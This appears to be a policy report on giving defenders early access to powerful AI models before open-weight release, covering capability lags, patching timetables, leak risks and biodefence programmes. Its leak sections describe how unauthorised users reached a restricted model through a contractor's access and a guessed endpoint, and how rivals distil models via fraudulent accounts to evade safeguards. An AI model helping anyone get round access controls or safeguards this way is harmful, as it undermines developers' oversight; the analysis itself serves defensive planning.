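Lags measured on general benchmarks are easier to find but are a poor substitute for lags measured in cyber. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch's general index and found an average lag of four months since January, about two or three months less than Epoch's later figure for cyber. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead found a shorter lag in cyber than in general capability. CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it about four months behind.

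One reason is that developers can train a model for one skill without improving the others as much, as with GLM-5.3's jump in exploit building. General indexes also include skills that have little to do with hacking, and the lag varies a great deal from skill to skill. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

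The measured lag also depends on which dates and closed models are compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model equalled or beat an open-weight model's score and the release of the open-weight model's weights. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because it was still the best open-weight model. The 64-day figure is more useful for planning a window because it measures how long the closed model's users had before everyone could download an equivalent. Raschka leaves out closed models that were not yet public, so his method would miss the months when Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview.

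All these lags compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of the best open-weight model, when planning a window, needs to know how soon another open-weight model will match its own, which can happen much sooner. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when Z.ai released it in June. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which did better, on 27 July, at most eight weeks later. If Z.ai had instead started a 90-day window for GLM-5.2 on its June release date, Kimi K3 would have ended defenders' head start well before the window closed. This is only one case, but it would be unwise for such a developer to count on half a year before another open-weight model catches up.

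### A worked timetable

The following example shows what a window of a given length can achieve. Its stage lengths are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a limited set of flaws in well-maintained software:

- Onboarding takes 3 weeks, search 4, verification 3, repair 6 and installation 8.
- The window opens on day 0, when the developer starts onboarding, and ends when it publishes the weights.
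- There is no leak, and no equivalent model appears before the release.

If the stages run one after another, the work takes 24 weeks. Defenders can use the model from day 21, so their head start is three weeks shorter than the window.

A 30-day window, as long as the period in the US government's voluntary 2026 framework, gives defenders a head start of 9 days. When the weights come out, they have done about a third of their searching and repaired nothing. A 90-day window, as long as Project Zero's usual limit for a single flaw, gives them 69 days, enough to find and verify the flaws but finish only about half the repairs. A 180-day window gives them 159 days, enough to finish the searching, verification and repairs with 12 days to spare.

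Real defenders would not wait for the last flaw before verifying the first. Suppose they divide the flaws into n equal batches and pass each batch on as soon as it is ready. Search, verification and repair each handle one batch at a time, so a batch takes 1/n of each stage's full length. Installation still takes eight weeks for every batch, because users are slow to update however few patches there are, but several batches can be going out at once. The total time in weeks is then

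T = 3 + (4 + 3 + 6)/n + (n − 1)/n × 6 + 8.

The second term is the time for one batch to pass through search, verification and repair. The third is the time the remaining batches spend waiting for repair, the slowest of the three stages. With four batches, T is 18.75 weeks, or about 131 days. Smaller batches shorten T only a little more, because however large n becomes, T cannot fall below 17 weeks, the sum of onboarding, repair and installation.

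If the developer has vetted and prepared its defenders beforehand, the window can begin at A, which shortens the whole process by three weeks, to about 110 days.

| Window | One stage after another | Four overlapping batches | Four batches, onboarding done beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | A third of the search done | A quarter of the flaws found, none repaired | A quarter repaired, users one week into installing |
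| 90 days | All flaws verified, repairs half done | All repaired, no batch fully installed | All repaired, half fully installed |
| 180 days | All installed on day 168 | All installed on day 131 | All installed on day 110 |

Better organisation helps the 90-day window the most. Even then, only patches for flaws found in the first two weeks of searching reach all users before the release. Defenders should therefore search the most important software first. Flaws they find later may still be worth fixing before the release, but users will need some other protection, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, until they install the patch.

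Defenders finish the work within the 180-day window in every version of the example, but that window also leaves the most time for something to go wrong. Suppose another laboratory releases an equivalent model on day 120. If the stages run one after another, the repairs are finished but users have had only eight days to install them. If the work runs in overlapping batches, half the flaws are fully dealt with. If the developer had also completed onboarding beforehand, all the repairs would have been installed ten days earlier. A developer can do more to protect defenders against an early E by preparing them than by announcing a later R.

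The six weeks allowed for repair is the assumption most likely to fail. Anthropic's open-source search found many more flaws than maintainers could handle. Its dashboard counted 421 patches in late August and 629 on 2 November, an increase of about 21 a week. By then, nearly 4,500 flaws reported to maintainers had no known patch, and fixing them all at that rate would take about four years. Many of those flaws are minor and some need no fix, but no window that a developer would accept is long enough to repair everything a strong model can find. The developer and its defenders therefore have to agree beforehand which flaws must be fixed before release. Funding maintainers may also shorten the work more than another month of access would.

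### When defenders already have a better model

Early access adds less when the open-weight model is less capable than closed models that defenders already use. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable in hacking than public closed models such as Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of AISI's 32-step network attack, while the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Defenders who have already searched their code for vulnerabilities with either of these closed models would probably learn little from searching it again with GLM-5.2.

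For such a defender, A in the formula should be the date it first had any model at least as good as the one to be released. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which is close to GLM-5.2 in hacking ability, on 5 February, so by June its users had had it for about four months. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 back for two weeks and given it to those defenders, they would have gained two more weeks to repair flaws and install the fixes, but no new ability to search for flaws.

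Those two weeks might still be useful because many known flaws are waiting for patches, but the benefit would come from the delay rather than from early access to the model. Z.ai could have provided the same benefit by announcing the release date and asking maintainers to deal with their most serious open reports first, without the risk of an early recipient misusing the model.

Some defenders cannot use the better closed models. They may face refusals, as Hugging Face did, be in a country the provider excludes, or lack the money. At the prices AISI quotes, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. For these defenders, A has not yet arrived, and early access to a weaker model can help. A developer whose model trails the frontier should therefore reserve its early-access places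 for them rather than for companies that have used Mythos since April.

A developer can adjust the length of the window in the same way. If the defensive work takes T days and defenders have already had an equivalent closed model for G days, the window needs to last only T − G days, or zero if G is larger. In the timetable, prepared defenders who work in batches need 110 days. With a four-month lag in hacking, at the short end of AISI's range, they would have finished about ten days before the open-weight release and would need no window. If that lag fell to 64 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at release, they would need about 46 more days. This assumes that defenders started work as soon as they had the closed model. Many did not, so before setting the date, a developer can ask them which repairs they have finished.

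## What can leak during the window

A leak can end defenders' head start before the planned release date, but some leaks give away much more than others and are harder to reverse. The table lists five kinds of leak.

| Leak | What attackers gain | Can the developer reverse it? | How it would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use the hosted model | The model's abilities for a time, plus any results they save | It can end the access but not recover saved results | Usage logs or a tip-off |
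| Someone steals the weights | Permanent use, with no monitoring and removable safeguards | No | Large transfers out of the network, or copies online |
| Someone discloses unpatched findings | Targets they can attack without the model | Only by getting the flaws fixed | Publication, or attacks on those flaws |
| A rival trains a model on the answers | A partial copy of the abilities | It can stop further copying only | Similar behaviour across many accounts |
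| Word spreads that a capability exists | A reason to pursue it, and something to steal | No | News reports |

### Outsiders in Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known leak from the 2026 programmes involved a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they belonged to a Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased AI models, and that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

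One of the people who gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with a guess about the model's online address, based on how Anthropic had named earlier models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the naming information to an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the techniques as ordinary and well known.

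The unauthorised use lasted at least two weeks, as long as Z.ai's entire delay for GLM-5.3, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Its members reportedly used the model to build simple websites. Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* explains that they avoided security work partly because it might have alerted Anthropic. It also quotes an expert, Olejnik, who argued that Anthropic should have been able to stop them because it could log and track use of the model. His criticism is fair, since only about 50 outside organisations were supposed to have access. But a filter that looks for attacks would not flag someone building a website, so a developer also has to check that each user is on the access list.

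Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' environments and had no evidence that the problem extended further. EM360Tech listed what remained unknown, including how long the access lasted, whether the users had saved or shared any results, and whether they had reached other unreleased models. One member of the group claimed they had reached other unreleased models, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases between December 2025 and August 2026, found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos. This is consistent with the story about websites, but it is the company's own finding and does not answer EM360Tech's questions.

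*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security chief, who concluded that China must already have gained access too. He offered no evidence. Still, the lack of other known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency would not show a journalist what it had done, as the Discord group did.

### Stolen weights

The LLaMA leak was much harder to contain. In February 2023 Meta announced the LLaMA family of language models and sent the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, using a file-sharing network in which people who download a file also pass it on. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those on private machines. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. LLaMA was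 too weak to do much damage, but a stronger model's weights would have spread in the same way.

Anthropic had more options because its users never held the weights. It could close the contractor's route or switch the model off, as it did in June after the Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

The size of the weights gives a developer some chance of noticing a theft. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Copying them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 35 hours, so limits on outgoing traffic could give security staff time to react. But size alone is not much protection. Anthropic describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company.

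Keeping the weights away from ordinary office systems also helps. In October 2026 outside researchers used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages. Anthropic said they did not reach the weights, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it.

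### Unpatched findings

Leaked internal messages can be serious if they describe unfixed flaws, because a thief who has them needs neither the model nor much skill in finding flaws. The lists of flaws can be long, given the backlog of unpatched reports from Anthropic's open-source search. Criminals already look for such information. One attacker in Anthropic's September report appeared to collect vulnerability reports from HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws for rewards, while preparing attacks on particular companies.

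A leak of findings is hard to detect because several researchers may find the same flaw within days, so an attack on a listed flaw does not prove that the list leaked. As with any broken embargo, the remedy is to publish a patch or workaround at once, but a stolen list could require this for hundreds of flaws on the same day.

### Copying a model through its answers

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but object when a rival does it secretly and on a large scale. The rival can do this without breaking in, by opening many accounts, asking questions and keeping the answers.

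In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of copying a closed model in this way to build Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot later published. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin had denied such accusations the day before and credited the model's own architecture, according to ComplexDiscovery. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the claim and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

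Some AI researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims, and others doubted that there had been enough time. Fable 5 became public on 9 June, and Anthropic withdrew it three days later because of the Commerce Department's order. Kimi K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5's release. The short interval is a good reason to doubt that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but a weaker reason to doubt that it learned from Anthropic's older models.

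Later evidence mostly concerns those older models. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. It said that in one ten-day period Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and that nearly all of the requests went to Opus models. On 8 September three US agencies published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory names Moonshot, according to CyberScoop. The general accusation is now better supported than it was in July, but the specific claim about Fable remains unproven. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and outsiders would need Anthropic's account records to check the attribution.

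Restricted access seems to protect against distillation. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It also said that Z.ai tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. A defender window could attract similar attempts, because its members need a version that refuses less. A rival with one member's login could collect many useful answers before anyone noticed. In another case Anthropic described, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

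Closing the account would stop the copying but would not remove what the rival's model had already learned. If the rival then published its weights, those abilities would spread "beyond any single government's control", as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* puts it.

### News that a capability exists

In late March 2026, at least a week before Project Glasswing began, Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 files open to the public. One was a draft blog post about Mythos, a model that posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, according to Fortune (2026). Attackers who read about it gained no new ability, but they learned what to steal, and rival laboratories learned that such a model was possible. An equivalent model may arrive sooner as a result, though nobody has measured the effect.

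How much attackers gain depends on how much detail the developer reveals. Advance notice that a model is good at breaking into browsers gives them little, but if the developer also names the faulty component, they can search it for the flaw with models they already have. An announcement also attracts people who want to try the model, and the Discord group gained access on the day Anthropic announced its model. Developers should finish and test their access controls before announcing anything.

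### How group size and time add up

The chance of a leak rises with the number of organisations and with the time they have access. The formula for lost copies of the weights also covers this if p becomes each organisation's chance of causing any kind of leak in a given month. Over t months, the probability of at least one leak among n organisations is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

If each organisation has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a leak each month, 50 organisations with access for six months have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one leak, and 200 organisations have about a 70 per cent chance. Cutting the window to two months lowers the figure for 200 organisations to 33 per cent. To keep that figure below 10 per cent for the full six months, each organisation's monthly chance of a leak would have to be less than 0.009 per cent.

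Nobody has measured p, so the formula is more useful for comparing plans than for predicting leaks. In a group of 50, one more member adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a leak over six months. That increase is worth accepting to include the maker of a widely used operating system, but not to include a firm that would only check its own office network.

The formula again assumes that a leak at one organisation does not make a leak at another more likely. This is unrealistic because many members use the same cloud hosts, login services and contractors. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that the breach at Mercor began with the compromised LiteLLM package. Anthropic describes a break-in at one software supplier that gave criminals data from about 200 of the supplier's customers.

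For a given p, shared suppliers make it less likely that any member leaks, but more likely that a leak affects many members. In the extreme case, all members depend on one supplier and either all leak or none does. The probability of a leak over six months is then only 0.6 per cent, whether there are 50 members or 200. But that figure assumes a p of 0.1 per cent, which is too low if the supplier is easier to break into than its customers.

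The developer's own contractors add a risk that does not depend on the size of the group. If this risk is s per month, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − s)^t × (1 − p)^(nt).

With s at 1 per cent, even a programme with a single member has about a 6 per cent chance of a leak in six months. Lindner argued that the Mythos leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A larger group is riskier, but the outsiders reportedly got in through an Anthropic contractor, so admitting fewer partners would not have kept them out.

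### Safeguards and their costs

Hosted access remains the most important safeguard, although defenders have to send private code to somebody else's servers. Individual accounts make stolen access easier to find and stop. Each person, including the developer's contractors, should log in under their own name with a second proof of identity, so that nobody can use the model just by knowing its address. This adds administrative work whenever staff change, which is a burden for volunteer projects.

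Detecting outsiders requires logs, but logs can contain members' code and unfixed flaws, which makes them worth stealing. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining customers' data. That protects privacy, but after an alert, investigators may not be able to tell what an intruder learned. Keeping the logs only until the window closes would be a reasonable compromise.

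Developers can also limit what the model gives out, for example by hiding its detailed reasoning or capping the number of requests. Anthropic said in October that its measures against distillation had, in early results, cut the data rivals could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). However, some customers had to change their software, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. A cap on requests would hinder defenders more, because scanning a large codebase takes many requests. The developer could raise the cap for a member that names the project it is scanning.

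Admitting organisations in stages lowers the chance of a leak by shortening the time that the whole group has access. If each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak each month, giving 200 organisations access for a six-month window carries a 70 per cent chance of at least one leak. If 50 start at once and the other 150 join for the last two months, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. The later members have much less time to use the model, so makers of widely used software should be in the first group.

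Findings should be kept in a separate system from the model, divided so that each member sees only the flaws it has to fix. A stolen login then exposes only a small part of the list of flaws, but members may investigate the same flaw without knowing that others are doing so. A small coordinating team can prevent this only if it holds the full list, and that copy needs the strongest protection.

### Responding to a leak

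Before the window opens, the developer should decide who will handle a leak and what would change the release date. If outsiders are using the hosted model, the developer should cut off their access, replace any exposed logins and check the logs for flaws they may have found. The other members can keep working, and the release date can stay the same. If findings have leaked, the developer should tell the affected maintainers the same day and help them publish patches or workarounds. Releasing the weights would make the maintainers' work harder.

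The developer should consider an early release if the weights themselves leak. If one thief seems to be keeping them private, the developer should still wait until the planned date, to keep the weights from other attackers, and ask defenders to concentrate on the fixes they can install soonest. If anyone can download the stolen copy, as with LLaMA, further delay mainly hurts law-abiding defenders who won't use it. The developer should then publish an official copy, perhaps after a few days for members to release finished patches. The same reasoning applies if a rival publishes an equally capable model, whether or not it used distillation.

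The developer should confirm that a leaked copy is genuine and that the public can download it before releasing the weights early, because a release based on a false rumour cannot be undone. Promising to publish after any leak would be a mistake, since it would give anyone impatient for the weights a reason to leak them.

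## Early access for biological defence

A software maker can send a finished patch to millions of machines within hours, but most biological defences also need laboratory tests, factories and deliveries, and vaccines need trials on thousands of volunteers. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for using AI against epidemics, gives the reason: "Biology is physical". A few months of early access can speed up the computer work but does much less for the rest. All the evidence from access programmes comes from closed models.

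### What defenders could do in a few months

Among biological defenders, DNA-synthesis companies do the work most like patching software. They make DNA to order, and many check each order against known dangerous sequences. But AI can design a sequence that works like a dangerous one without closely resembling it. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that some such designs got past screening software. They had kept the finding confidential while the software's suppliers improved it, but the updated versions still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. With early access to a new model, screening companies could test and update their software in the same way before the model was available to download.

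Fourth Eon Biosecurity screens orders by what a sequence is likely to do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, Fourth Eon planned to test whether OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, could help it analyse sequences and write threat assessments. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) instead describes adapting the company's SynthID watermark so that synthesis companies can recognise AI-generated sequences. This would help less with an open-weight model, because someone running it privately could probably skip the step that adds the watermark.

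Diagnostic laboratories could use a new model to check whether their existing tests would still detect altered versions of a virus. They could also improve the software for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Google DeepMind thinks its AlphaEvolve agent can make this analysis faster and cheaper. Biodefence agencies could use a model to simulate epidemics and revise their response plans, then test them in exercises.

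Vaccine and drug developers could use early access to narrow the list of candidates. Anthropic had its closed model Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 targets in the body or on viruses, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly 50 per cent worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. One target was on the Nipah virus, which is often fatal. The model's best design for it attached about ten times as strongly as the best public competition entries aimed at the same site, though an entry aimed at a different site did about as well. Strong attachment is only an early step towards a medicine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the average time from finding a drug target to US approval at roughly 10 to 15 years.

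The following table separates work that could fit into an early access window from work that could not, based on an estimate of what each job involves.

| Defence | Possible within months | Likely to take longer |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Testing and updating the software | Getting every supplier to screen orders |
| Outbreak detection | Improving analysis software, checking existing tests | Approving new tests, equipping laboratories |
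| Response planning | Running exercises, rewriting plans | Hiring staff, changing how agencies buy supplies |
| Vaccines and treatments | Choosing designs, starting laboratory tests | Human trials, manufacturing, delivery |
| Masks and clean air | Deciding what to order | Building stockpiles, refitting buildings |

An agency that learns which kinds of pathogen a model could help someone make cannot remove people's susceptibility to them the way a software maintainer can usually patch a flaw, and it usually cannot vaccinate everyone against a disease that does not yet exist. The list of possible threats would itself be dangerous if it leaked, because the agency could not respond by publishing a patch. Agencies should therefore use early access mainly to work on defences that protect against many pathogens.

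### Access programmes for biology

OpenAI has published the most about its programmes. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" biological capability, a rating that requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offered selected institutions a less restricted service, because the ordinary safeguards hindered some legitimate research.

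GPT-Rosalind followed on 16 April 2026. OpenAI first offered it to US business customers, and was already working with Moderna and Amgen. Eligible organisations worldwide could apply from 11 September. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* adds an access route for academic laboratories at US universities.

Rosalind Biodefense, the part aimed at defenders, began on 29 May, according to Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (2026). OpenAI pays for developers of defensive tools to have access, and has extended access to selected US and allied government bodies. Besides Fourth Eon, the first recipients included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is working on treatments for new biological threats, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which wants to screen altered enzymes faster. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds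 vaccines against epidemic diseases, also received access.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), applicants need a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of their research and the ability to control who uses it. OpenAI also verifies businesses and runs compliance checks on them. It trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions but refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's widely available models have automated monitors that block unsafe answers as they are produced. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI instead looks for misuse afterwards and can revoke access. Checking afterwards is reasonable for a closed model with known users.

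OpenAI has a separate scheme for organisations that want to use its general models in biology. The contract in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* permits work on vaccines, diagnostics and biosecurity, among other things. Members must put someone in charge of insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. In its biodefence plan, OpenAI also rules out dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning certain experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful.

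When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it initially sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the company planned a trusted-access programme for selected biology researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmless and harmful work can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. In August the company diverted about 85 per cent fewer questions, which helped with everyday health questions but not with professional research.

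By 27 August, eleven weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic set up the programme with the US government, and R&D World described it in September as invitation-only and for selected US organisations. By late November researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Unlike Glasswing's members, the first scientists in the biology programme had no defender window, because they had to wait until after Fable 5's public release.

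Google's programme is broader but harder to assess. Google Cloud announced that all 17 US national laboratories would get accelerated access to Google DeepMind's tools, beginning with AI co-scientist, which helps researchers develop hypotheses. In July 2026 Google DeepMind reported more than 15 biosecurity partnerships over the previous year. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company was also widening access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners. The announcement did not explain how Google vets them.

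Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-design company, is the clearest example of a specialist developer offering help to defenders. During an outbreak, a dedicated unit will use the company's drug-design system on behalf of governments and non-profit organisations. Governments would receive only the designs, which limits leaks, but Isomorphic's staff may be unable to keep up if many governments ask for help at once. Much less is on record about defender programmes at other specialist developers.

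The published results are nearly all benchmark scores. For example, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4 per cent on OpenAI's test of life-science research tasks, compared with 58.8 per cent for the general model it came from. None of these announcements describes a case where the access helped someone catch a dangerous DNA order, detect an outbreak sooner or get a vaccine to trials faster. The programmes are only months old, so the lack of such cases is not evidence of failure, but it leaves no measured basis for deciding how long a biological window should be.

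### Is defence a multi-year task?

A short period of early access may not be enough for biological defence. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that sufficiently capable models might let attackers quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US government programme that funded the development and manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines.

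COVID-19 is a good test of the claim about defence because governments spent heavily and companies worked unusually fast. The table combines the histories of the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 2 |
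| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Both vaccines enter large trials | 198 |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech report that theirs works | 303 |
| 2 December 2020 | The UK authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 19 April 2021 | All US adults are eligible for vaccination | 464 |

"Multi-year" is too pessimistic if Amodei meant the time needed to get a first vaccine authorised, which took less than eleven months for Covid-19. It is a fairer description of the time needed to protect the world, since fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. Even that record speed was too slow for many people, as countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths by the time the UK authorised the first vaccine.

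Design took two of the 326 days to authorisation, so a model that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time. AI could probably contribute more than this suggests, because the designers relied on years of research into related coronaviruses. With a less familiar virus, a good model might replace some of that research or help developers avoid candidates that later fail. But people would still have to run the trials, build the production lines and deliver the doses.

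The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021 and CEPI pursues for vaccines, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. For COVID-19, it took 261 days just to get from the first volunteer's injection to the first authorisation. If the work before the first injection again took 65 days, only 35 would remain for human trials, their analysis and approval.

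CEPI plans to do much of the work before an outbreak. Developers make and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, so that they already have safety data and a production method when a related virus appears. Trial sites and factories also have to be ready in advance. The mission therefore partly supports Amodei's argument. Defence might take months after an attack, but only if governments and companies have already spent years preparing. Early access to a model could help researchers choose which prototypes to develop, but it could not provide trial sites or factories.

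### Evidence on how much models help novices

The claim that attack may be quick is harder to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the ordinary internet (76 people) or the internet plus the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without their external safety filters, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights than a trial of ordinary products would be.

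Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks represented the steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a safe stand-in. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

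The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), which is not a significant difference. The models seemed to help more with partial progress. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

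The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into capable virologists within weeks, but weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with access also varied widely in how they used the models, and two-fifths of them never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

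Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were beginners, who often could not tell when a model was wrong. The trial did not test trained biologists, who could notice the mistakes and ask better questions. However, a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, and the participants did not.

Models have also improved considerably since the trial. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help. It based this on its own capability assessments, which can't replace another laboratory trial. A month later it judged that Mythos 5.1 still fell short of the company's next biological risk tier, which R&D World describes as the ability to stand in for human experts in creating novel threats.

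A developer that wants better evidence about its own model would have to start early, because repeating the eight-week trial would take up most of a 90-day window, not counting recruitment and analysis. Running the trial on an unfinished version of the model would be more practical, and would leave the window for acting on the results.

### What has to start before the model exists

A few months of early access is enough to update DNA-screening software, check existing diagnostic tests on a computer, rehearse a response and draw up a shortlist of vaccine designs. Screening companies should have priority, because their updates can take effect before the release and cover many kinds of threat. Diagnostic laboratories need staff and samples ready when access begins, or they will spend the period preparing to test the model's suggestions. A rival's release can cut the head start short, so defenders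 would do better to begin even these tasks with models they can already use.

Factories, trial networks and stockpiles have to come earlier, and governments can start on them without a new model. In its biodefence plan, OpenAI asks governments to support manufacturing and surge capacity, meaning the ability to increase production quickly in an emergency. Masks and cleaner indoor air are especially good investments because they protect against many airborne diseases, including natural ones, and investing in them doesn't require predicting what a future model will be able to do.

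A few months of early access would be a poor safeguard if testing showed that a model could substantially help someone start a pandemic, because the slowest defences would still be years from ready when the weights came out. In that case, the developer should keep the weights private or remove the dangerous ability before publishing them. The Arc Institute tried the second approach with Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, by leaving viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Fine-tuning might still restore the missing ability, so the developer would have to test whether it does before release.

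## Getting open-weight developers to take part and to release on time

An open-weight developer that gives defenders early access loses sales and attention while it waits, and it has to run the model for people who may pay little. Most of the protection goes to others, and a rival can end that protection at any time by publishing an equivalent model. A developer that does take part may also get used to waiting and never publish the weights.

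### What waiting costs

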